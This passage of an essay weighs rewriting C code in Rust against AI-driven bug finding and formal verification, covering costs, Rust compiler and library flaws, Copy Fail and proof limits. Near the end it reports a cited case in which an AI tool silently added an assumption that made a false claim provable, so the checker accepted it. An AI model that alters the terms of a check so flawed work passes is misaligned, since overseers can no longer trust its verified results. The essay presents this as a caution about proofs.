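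The main government programme under way is DARPA's TRACTOR, short for Translating All C to Rust. It aims to produce Rust as good as a skilled developer would write. Dan Wallach, its programme manager, told Hurley (2024) that organisations can't afford to pay enough people to rewrite all their code by hand. According to *Translating Legacy Code for a Safer Future* (Barrett-Wilt, 2025), DARPA funds several teams, including a university-led team that received $5 million. MIT Lincoln Laboratory evaluates the results.

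Intel's 80 test projects came from TRACTOR's second round of tests. By August 2026, then, its tools could translate most small C programs that come with good tests. The libgit2 experiment suggests that larger programs could be translated too, but with much more repair work.

### The larger rewrites of 2026

Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a browser, moved to Rust in July. AI agents converted its 535,000 lines in 11 days, according to Botmonster Tech's *Big Rust rewrites of 2026* (2026). Bun's old language was Zig, not C, but Zig also leaves the programmer to manage memory. Bun (2026) lists use-after-frees and out-of-bounds writes that its developers kept having to fix, even though they tested every change with AddressSanitizer and fuzzed the program around the clock. (Anthropic owns Bun, and much of the rewrite used an early version of its Claude Fable 5.)

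Outsiders have also rewritten curl in Rust at least twice. One rewrite cost $8,600, according to its developers. Stenberg (2026), who leads curl, reports in *Actual curl rewrites in rust* that 185,000 lines of C became 340,000 lines of Rust in a little over three weeks. Curl's own developers fixed about 200 bugs during that time, and Stenberg doubts that the rewrites will keep up.

The first draft of a translation therefore cost about 5 cents per line of C for curl and 2 cents for the libgit2 program. At IFP's figure of $1 per line, most of the money would pay for the work after the first draft.

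Botmonster Tech notes that Linux, Windows, Android and Git are keeping their C code and adding Rust around it. This is still the usual choice for the largest programs.

### Rewriting compared with repeated repair

OpenAI's kernel run gives a rough price for finding and fixing vulnerabilities instead of rewriting the code. The search cost about 3 cents a line. Fixing all 1,724 confirmed vulnerabilities at IFP's figure of $3,000 each would add about 13 cents, for a total of about 16 cents a line. A rewrite at a dollar a line would cost about as much as six rounds of searching and fixing.

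If later rounds of search and repair find far fewer flaws, they will stay cheaper than a rewrite for many years. If each stronger model finds as many flaws as the last, the rewrite will have paid for itself after six rounds, or sooner if losses from attacks are included. An unchecked rewrite at 5 cents a line would cost less than one round, but putting it into service would be reckless.

These figures come only from the kernel, which is probably among the hardest programs to rewrite. Rewriting looks like a better option for a small library such as giflib, where checking is easy and many other programs benefit.

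### Reasons to leave the old code alone

Rewriting a program can introduce new flaws. Curl had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026 by mid-November, and Stenberg thinks a memory-safe language would probably have prevented 14 of them. A Rust version would have had fewer vulnerabilities only if the translation introduced fewer than 14, though this count may undervalue the rewrite if those 14 were more dangerous than the rest. Ubuntu's Rust replacements for basic commands, such as the one that copies files, have had 44 security advisories, none of them for memory bugs.

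The people who maintain a C program also know why it works as it does. Stenberg argues that curl's value comes from decades of decisions and user feedback that its source code doesn't fully record. If outsiders translate a library and then lose interest, users get another neglected library, in a language its old maintainers may not read. This worry is much weaker when a project's own developers do the rewriting, as at Bun. It is also weaker for a library that its maintainers abandoned years ago, because most of the knowledge has already been lost.

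C and C++ code is hardest to replace in some of the small devices that most need safer code, such as routers and controllers. Arvinte and Cornelius say that code that works directly with hardware can't be entirely safe Rust, and that some devices may not support Rust's compiler or its standard library. Developers are trying to let Rust use GCC, an older compiler that supports more kinds of processor. In September, Antoyo (2026) reported in *rustc_codegen_gcc* that the project had written many new patches but made little progress in getting GCC to accept them.

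Makers of aircraft, cars and medical devices must show regulators that their software is reliable, and a rewrite means gathering much of that evidence again. Ferrocene, a version of the Rust compiler approved for some safety-critical uses, removes some of that work. Even so, for a brake controller with no network connection, getting a rewrite approved could easily cost more than the attacks the rewrite would prevent.

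Old code can stay in use for decades. Banks and government offices still run COBOL, and weather forecasters still run Fortran, though both languages date from the 1950s. In April 2020 New Jersey's governor appealed for volunteers who knew COBOL, because the state's unemployment system depended on it. Owners kept these programs because they worked and replacing them was risky, and many owners of C code will decide the same way.

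COBOL's history is a good reason to expect C to survive, but it doesn't show that C is safe. An old COBOL payroll program rarely opens files from strangers, while a browser written in C or C++ does so all day. Owners of C code can also use cheap AI translation, which COBOL's owners didn't have for most of that history.

### What governments ask for

Governments have mostly given advice. In 2023 CISA and its partner agencies asked software makers to publish memory-safe roadmaps, which are plans for how and when to move away from unsafe languages. In guidance published in October 2024, CISA and the FBI called it dangerous to start new product lines for critical infrastructure in C or C++ when a memory-safe language could be used instead. They also asked makers to publish a roadmap for existing products by 1 January 2026, except for products whose support would end before 2030.

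The agencies' guidance is not binding. A roadmap can begin with new code and the most exposed components, so the agencies are not asking anyone to rewrite all their old C. DARPA's position is close to Gaynor's. It says the software engineering community now agrees that bug-finding tools are not enough.

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act legally requires manufacturers to deal with vulnerabilities for as long as they support a product, and most of its duties are due to apply from December 2027. This could make memory-unsafe code more expensive to keep, though the Act doesn't require a particular programming language.

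### What finished rewrites would have to show

The rewrites so far can't show whether C and C++ code in general can be replaced at a bearable cost, because developers chose which programs to rewrite. Google picked a library that was easy to check, and Bun's developers already wanted to leave Zig. A fairer test would start with 40 C libraries of different sizes, some of them neglected, and choose 20 at random to rewrite. Researchers would then follow all 40 for at least two years.

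They would need to publish:

- the full cost per line, including review, repairs and the work of switching users over
- the vulnerabilities found in each group when the same models search both with the same budget, with memory-safety flaws and logic flaws counted separately
- the differences in behaviour that users discover after release
- the time each group takes to fix a reported bug
- the share of dependent programs that adopt the new version

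At a dollar a line, rewriting a 50,000-line library costs $50,000. Using IFP's figure of $27,000 for the average loss per vulnerability, the rewrite pays for itself if it removes at least two more vulnerabilities than it adds. If most of the 20 rewrites do so and their maintainers keep up with bug reports, the cost of replacement will no longer be a good reason to keep similar libraries in C. If the rewrites add as many flaws as they remove, or few programs adopt them, owners would do better to spend the money on repairs and safer compilers.

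## What memory-safe languages leave exposed

AI models may find other flaws as easily as they find memory-safety flaws, as the Mozilla statement that LWN quotes suggests. If so, rewriting a C or C++ program in Rust would remove its memory-safety flaws, but AI models could still find the others. That would weaken the case for rewriting, which depends on easier discovery being a particular threat to memory-unsafe programs.

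Suppose a C program has 100 exploitable flaws, of which 70 are memory-safety flaws and 30 are logic flaws. A perfect Rust translation would keep only the 30 logic flaws. These numbers are invented.

| What attackers find | Flaws found in the C program | Flaws found in the Rust program |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of all flaws | 1 | 0.3 |
| 40% of memory-safety flaws, 5% of logic flaws | 29.5 | 1.5 |
| 40% of all flaws | 40 | 12 |

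Rewriting the C program in Rust leaves attackers 28 fewer flaws to find in both of the last two rows, so the rewrite doesn't lose its value when models get better at finding logic flaws. It may stop being enough, though, because in the last row attackers find 12 times as many flaws in the Rust program as they once found in the C program.

### What Rust guarantees

In safe Rust, every piece of data has one owner, and the compiler rejects a program that could use the data after the owner has released it. Several parts of a program may read the same data at once, or one part may change it, but not both. These rules, together with the length check on every list, prevent out-of-bounds access, use-after-free errors and data races.

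Memory-safe languages don't prevent logic flaws. They also don't stop an attacker from keeping a server offline by repeatedly making a program halt (a "panic" in Rust).

The guarantee also depends on code that the compiler can't fully check. Programs need unsafe Rust to communicate with the operating system and with C libraries, because this requires raw memory addresses. If the unsafe code is wrong, safe code that calls it can corrupt memory too. The compiler also has to apply Rust's rules correctly. Davidoff, who leads the Rust project's working group on secure code, ranks Rust's memory safety equal to Python's, above Go's and below that of JavaScript in a browser sandbox (*The unreasonable effectiveness of LLMs for auditing Rust code*, 2026).

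### Flaws in the standard library and the compiler

Nearly every Rust program uses the standard library, much of which is unsafe Rust behind functions that safe code can call. In November 2026 Bae reported that Microsoft's FORGE Lab had used Hyenas, its AI system for finding vulnerabilities, to discover several memory-safety flaws in the library. In some cases, a program containing only safe Rust could trigger undefined behaviour.

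Bae traces the flaws to three kinds of misplaced trust. The examples here are simplified illustrations, not the flaws themselves.

- Unsafe code may trust other code not to panic. Suppose a list runs an item's clean-up code before recording that the item is gone. If the clean-up panics, the list still counts the item and may release its memory twice.
- It may trust code that the caller supplies. If that code promises three items and delivers four, unsafe code that reserved space for three can write past the end.
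- It may trust the underlying system, for instance by accepting a length from the operating system without checking it.

Rust packages can still have memory-safety flaws. RustSec's *Advisories with keyword 'memory-safety'*, part of the Rust community's list of known flaws, includes advisories from September 2026 alone for four packages that could misuse memory if an item's clean-up code panicked. An attacker usually can't choose what clean-up code a program runs, so many of these flaws are probably hard for an outsider to trigger.

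In December, Anthropic published a finding that bugs in the Rust compiler can allow memory errors even in programs with no faulty unsafe code. The company had asked Claude to prove that safe Rust is type-safe, meaning that a program can't treat one kind of data as another. *Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Claude found several dozen problems instead. In one case, the compiler accepts a five-line program that it should reject, which takes a reference to an item in a list, frees the item, and then uses the reference.

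Developers traced the mistake to a compiler change in April 2019. The issue was still open on 3 December 2026, along with about 178 similar ones. Anthropic describes its findings as bugs rather than vulnerabilities in the usual sense, which seems right, because few people would write such a program by accident. But a malicious contributor could write one deliberately, and reviewers who check only a package's unsafe code would miss it.

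The Rust compiler is written mostly in Rust. A logic flaw in its memory-safe code can therefore create memory-safety flaws in the programs it compiles, and rewriting more of the compiler in a safe language would not rule that out.

The third case is a virtual machine monitor, a program that lets a cloud company run several customers' systems separately on one computer. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview found a memory-corruption flaw in one written in a memory-safe language. The flaw is in an unsafe operation and lets a malicious customer's system write outside its bounds into the host computer's memory.

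Carlini and colleagues say that such a program can't avoid unsafe operations, because it has to control hardware. An attacker could easily crash the host through this flaw, but Mythos Preview couldn't build an exploit that did more. Even so, this is the most worrying of the three cases, because the program runs systems that strangers supply, and its purpose is to confine those systems.

### Audits of Rust packages

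*rust-in-peace* (Sergei G, 2026), a post to the oss-security mailing list, describes a larger sample from a search of Rust packages using AI agents. By 6 August the search had produced 63 validated findings, each with an input or program that reproduced the problem. The researcher had sent 71 reports to maintainers, who had fixed or otherwise resolved 33. Two of the findings were in Chromium's Rust code for images, and six were in OpenAI's coding agent Codex.

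The post lists these kinds of flaw:

- panics and other ways to make a program stop responding
- inputs that make a program take far too long
- numbers that a program cuts short before unsafe code uses them
- functions that let safe code break the memory rules
- ordinary logic flaws

A mistake in safe code can become a memory error when unsafe code relies on the result. For example, if a program stores the length 65,537 in an unsigned 16-bit integer, which can only hold values from 0 to 65,535, the length may be cut to 1. Unsafe code may then reserve space for one item and copy in 65,537.

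The post doesn't give a breakdown of the findings by severity. Seven had led to private security advisories that maintainers had accepted or were drafting or reviewing, which is only a rough sign of how many were serious. Panics and slow inputs can take a service offline, but they don't give an attacker control of the machine. The researcher points out that a minor package may be two or three layers below a browser or a server. Users of the larger program get a fix only after every package in between has adopted it.

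Davidoff's own audit in June, which used GPT-5.5 and concentrated on memory-safety flaws, found dozens of issues in widely used packages but nothing "truly devastating". The worst was an out-of-bounds write in an image decoder, which affected only 32-bit computers and needed a very large image. Davidoff had fuzzed that package before without finding the flaw. The audit found no memory-safety flaws in a different decoder for the same format, one that Firefox and Chromium are adopting.

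Davidoff could easily reject false reports because Rust has an unusually strict crash oracle called Miri. It runs a program one instruction at a time and reports breaches of the language's memory rules, including some that AddressSanitizer would miss. Davidoff reported a bug only if the model could write a test that triggered a Miri error. Miri is slow, and because it can't run C code, it doesn't help much where Rust calls old C libraries.

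Severe flaws also occur in Rust packages. The security feed CraftedSignal lists a critical one in a package for opening zip archives. An archive describes each file in two places, and when the descriptions differ, an attacker may be able to overwrite other files or run code. This is a logic flaw, and Rust's memory rules don't govern which description a program uses.

### Comparing the number and severity of flaws

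The existence of these flaws shows that Rust's guarantee is imperfect, but C offers no such guarantee, so the useful comparison is how many flaws each has. Davidoff estimates that 95% of the code in public Rust packages is safe Rust. If the rest were as error-prone as C++, Rust would have a twentieth as many memory-safety flaws. Davidoff puts the actual reduction at about a thousandfold, in line with Google's figure for Android. If $u$ is the share of unsafe code and $r$ its error rate relative to C++, then

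$$\frac{1}{u \cdot r} = 1{,}000$$

If $u = 0.05$, then $r = 0.02$, so a line of unsafe Rust would have about a fiftieth as many known flaws as a line of C++. Reviewers know exactly which lines to examine, which probably explains part of the difference. Fewer people have searched Rust code, which may explain some of the rest. But even if AI searches made the number of known memory-safety flaws in Rust ten times larger and found no new ones in C++, Rust code overall would still have a hundredth as many per line as C++.

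Advisory counts can overstate or understate the risk. Rust developers treat a library function as faulty if any safe code could make it misuse memory, even if no existing program does so. In C, they would usually blame whoever called the function wrongly. RustSec had reached entry number 452 for 2026 by early November, but it labels many entries as informational notices of unsoundness. Others are more serious, such as an out-of-bounds read in a database package, which RustSec rates as high severity.

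CVE counts understate the flaws in the Rust project itself. stack.watch (2026) lists 25 CVEs in Rust from 2018 to 2025, and the only one from 2025 was for a mistake in handling file paths. Most of the roughly 178 open compiler issues presumably have no CVE, because Rust's maintainers treat them as ordinary bugs.

On the evidence so far, flaws in Rust code are also less severe than those in C. Mythos Preview could only use the virtual machine flaw to cause a crash, and Davidoff's worst finding needed unusual conditions, whereas OpenAI's search of the Linux kernel produced 948 working exploits in one run. The gap may be smaller than it looks, because OpenAI spent over a million dollars on that search and nobody has published an equally expensive attack on Rust code. But it would have to shrink enormously before C became the more secure choice.

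### Searching for logic flaws without a crash oracle

Before a tool can check a program for logic flaws, somebody has to write down the rules specific to that program. *No Room for Bugs* (Hellerstein, 2026) gives the example "every voter can only vote once".

*Finding Bugs* (matklad, 2026) gives a harmless example of a logic flaw. An old version of a Rust package for searching text searched "zabb" for either "b" or any character followed by "abb". It should have matched the whole text, but it returned only "b". The program didn't crash and every memory access was valid, so an ordinary fuzzer could have tried that input and reported nothing.

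The programmer matklad found the mistake, and a second bug, by fuzzing the package and comparing each answer with a known right one. matklad admits that this is weak evidence about fuzzing, because the target was known in advance. The comparison also worked only because another program can calculate the right answer to a text search, whereas no program can calculate which employees should see a hospital's records.

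Another approach is to infer the rules from the code. Engler, Chen and colleagues did this long before language models, in *Bugs as Deviant Behavior*, by looking for contradictions. If a function uses an address and only afterwards checks whether it is empty, the programmer has assumed two incompatible things, and at least one line is wrong. This method needs no description of what the program is for, but it catches only violations of rules that can be inferred from the code.

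Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) compares four ways of using models to find logic flaws. Each method had three attempts at each of 21 flaws that developers had already fixed in SQLite, two compression libraries and an image library. Antipov's *Linux, к твоему контролёру есть вопросы* (2026) gives the results for Mythos 5 when the researchers told the model which rule the program had broken.

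| Method | What happens | Flaws found, out of 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Informal proof | The model tries to argue that the code always follows the rule, and examines any step that fails | 21 |
| Code review | The model reads the code as an agent and looks for flaws | 20 |
| Symbolic execution | A tool works out which inputs would break the rule | 13 |
| Fuzzing | A fuzzer generates inputs, and checks from the model test the rule | 1 |

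Fuzzing did surprisingly badly, given that it could reach three-quarters of the C flaws planted in DARPA's final. The lack of an oracle (a way to check whether the program has misbehaved) can't fully explain this, because the model had been given the rule. The fuzzer still had to find, by chance, an input that broke the rule.

Without being told the rule, the model found 11 flaws by code review and 8 by informal proof. That difference could easily be chance in so small a test. The drop from the 20 or 21 it found when told the rule is much larger, and it suggests that working out what a program should do is now a bigger obstacle than reading the code.

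Newer models are overcoming that obstacle. Without the rules, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one of the 21 flaws in the test set, Claude Opus 5.5 found 13 and Mythos 5.2 found 15. Newer models also memorized some of these old flaws in training, so the real improvement is probably smaller. But memorization can't explain all the results, because the searches also found 316 flaws outside the test set. Of those, 189 were already known or fixed, and Anthropic is reporting the other 127.

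Some of the newly found vulnerabilities in other software were serious. One in macOS let any user of a computer change the ownership of its system files and take full control. Apple's newer hardware memory protections don't stop this attack because it doesn't corrupt memory.

Informal proofs also revealed more than 100 mistakes in the Linux kernel's eBPF verifier, which checks whether small programs are safe to run inside the kernel. One, present since 2020, was an error in how the verifier determined when an address could be empty. As a result, it approved programs that could make a dangerous memory read, which an ordinary user could exploit to gain greater privileges. The verifier is written in C, but a Rust version with the same faulty logic would have approved the same programs.

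People still have to confirm many of these findings. Faisal reports that Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic, who isn't a Rust expert, had experienced Rust developers check the compiler example before he filed it. Carlini has held back other candidates until someone can check them. The expert hours per report in the cost formula for a validated finding will therefore usually be higher for logic flaws than for crashes. This checking slows honest researchers who don't want to waste maintainers' time. An attacker can confirm a suspected flaw alone by testing it on a private copy of the software, for example by seeing whether it opens a file that should be inaccessible.

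### Whether Rust would have prevented Copy Fail

On 29 April 2026 the security firm Theori disclosed Copy Fail, a flaw that had been in the Linux kernel since 2017. The University of Toronto's *“Copy Fail” Linux kernel LPE and container escape* (2026) explains that Taeyang Lee of Theori found it with AI-assisted analysis from Xint's researchers. The flaw let ordinary users alter the kernel's in-memory copy of any file they could read, four bytes at a time, and so take control of the machine.

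In *Copy.Fail Linux Vulnerability*, Schneier calls Copy.Fail "the worst Linux vulnerability in years". One exploit worked unchanged on most versions of Linux and didn't depend on lucky timing. It left the copy of the file on disk unaltered, so tools that look for altered files didn't detect the attack.

The blog post *CVE-2026-31431* classifies Copy Fail as a logic flaw that came from three design decisions. In 2011 developers added an encryption routine that used four bytes of its output area as scratch space. This was safe while the routine had its own memory. In 2015 the kernel began letting ordinary programs use routines of this type. After a later change, the output area could include the kernel's copy of a file, and the scratch bytes could overwrite part of that copy.

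A line-by-line translation into Rust would almost certainly have kept the flaw. The kernel had given the routine that memory to write to, so a check on the length of the whole area would have passed.

A redesign in Rust might have prevented this bug, because Rust distinguishes permission to read data from permission to change it. If the kernel's developers had marked the copy of the file as read-only, the compiler would have rejected any safe code that passed it to a routine for writing. But kernel code starts from raw memory addresses, and someone would have had to write the unsafe Rust that decides which ones are read-only. Rust would have given that person a good place to state the rule that C developers overlooked for nine years, but they would still have needed to notice it.

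### What a mathematical proof covers

Formal verification means proving that a program follows a stated rule on every input. A small, trusted program called a proof checker checks each step of the proof. Copy Fail let a user's request change a file that the user wasn't allowed to change. The rule against this is easy to state, and in principle a proof could have covered it in any language, including C.

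The best-known example is seL4, an operating system core with about 8,700 lines of C. Its developers proved that the code does exactly what its specification says. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) puts the effort at 20 person-years, or roughly 435 lines per person per year. At that rate, the Linux kernel's 40 million lines would take about 92,000 person-years.

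*Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) points out that language models are well suited to writing proofs because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the model can try again.

In October 2026 Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, in some cases after first fixing bugs it found. They started from test programs that call each library. For a test program $T$ and a size limit $n$, a typical result has the form

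$$\text{for every input } x \text{ with } |x| \le n, \quad T(x) \text{ causes no memory error}$$

This is far stronger than passing a test. If $n$ were 100 bytes, there would be about $10^{241}$ possible inputs, more than any fuzzer could try. The proofs also cover the compiled program, so they would expose a compiler mistake like the one in Rust.

A result of this form doesn't cover:

- inputs larger than $n$
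- parts of the library that the test program never calls
- programs that run several threads at once
- versions for other processors, since these proofs are for RISC-V chips and most servers use x86
- wrong answers that cause no memory error

The processor limit may not last. Eight days later, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presented a machine-checked proof covering a complete x86 program on Linux, including the standard C library it uses. But this was one program, and the work combined AI models with expert guidance.

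Proofs like these are a real alternative to rewriting a small C library. Within their limits, they can rule out memory errors without changing the language or requiring other programs to switch. Rust gives a weaker assurance, since it depends on the unsafe code and the compiler being correct, but it covers all the safe code in a program from the start and requires no test programs.

Proofs can cover logic too. Category Labs, which develops blockchain software, proved that any transaction its system accepts can pay its fees. This rule is specific to that system, and a tool that detects bugs only by watching for crashes could not have checked it. Category Labs' *finding bugs that frontier models miss* says one part of the proof took four person-weeks in July 2025, and that current AI agents could probably do over 95% of that part.

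That proof concerned a simplified mathematical model of the system, and somebody has to make sure such a model matches the code. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) gives an example where the two didn't match. Claude was asked to describe a particular program that keeps several computers in agreement, but it reproduced a description from the research paper behind the program. That description passed every check and had little to do with the actual program.

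The rule itself can also be wrong. Tolmach and Klaus describe an AI tool that had to express the false claim that if $3^x = 5$, then $3^{x+2} = 51$. The right answer is 45. The tool silently required $x$ to be a whole number. No whole number satisfies $3^x = 5$, and in logic anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false claim became provable and a proof checker would accept it. In another study they cite, an agent's formal statements compiled 89.5% of the time but had the right meaning only 60.5% of the time.

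Copy Fail would have been hard to catch even with the right rule. A proof that the encryption routine stayed within the memory it received would probably have succeeded despite the flaw. Catching it would have required a proof that covered a user's request all the way through the encryption code, the interface to it and the kernel's file storage, and somebody would have had to repeat that proof each time one of them changed.
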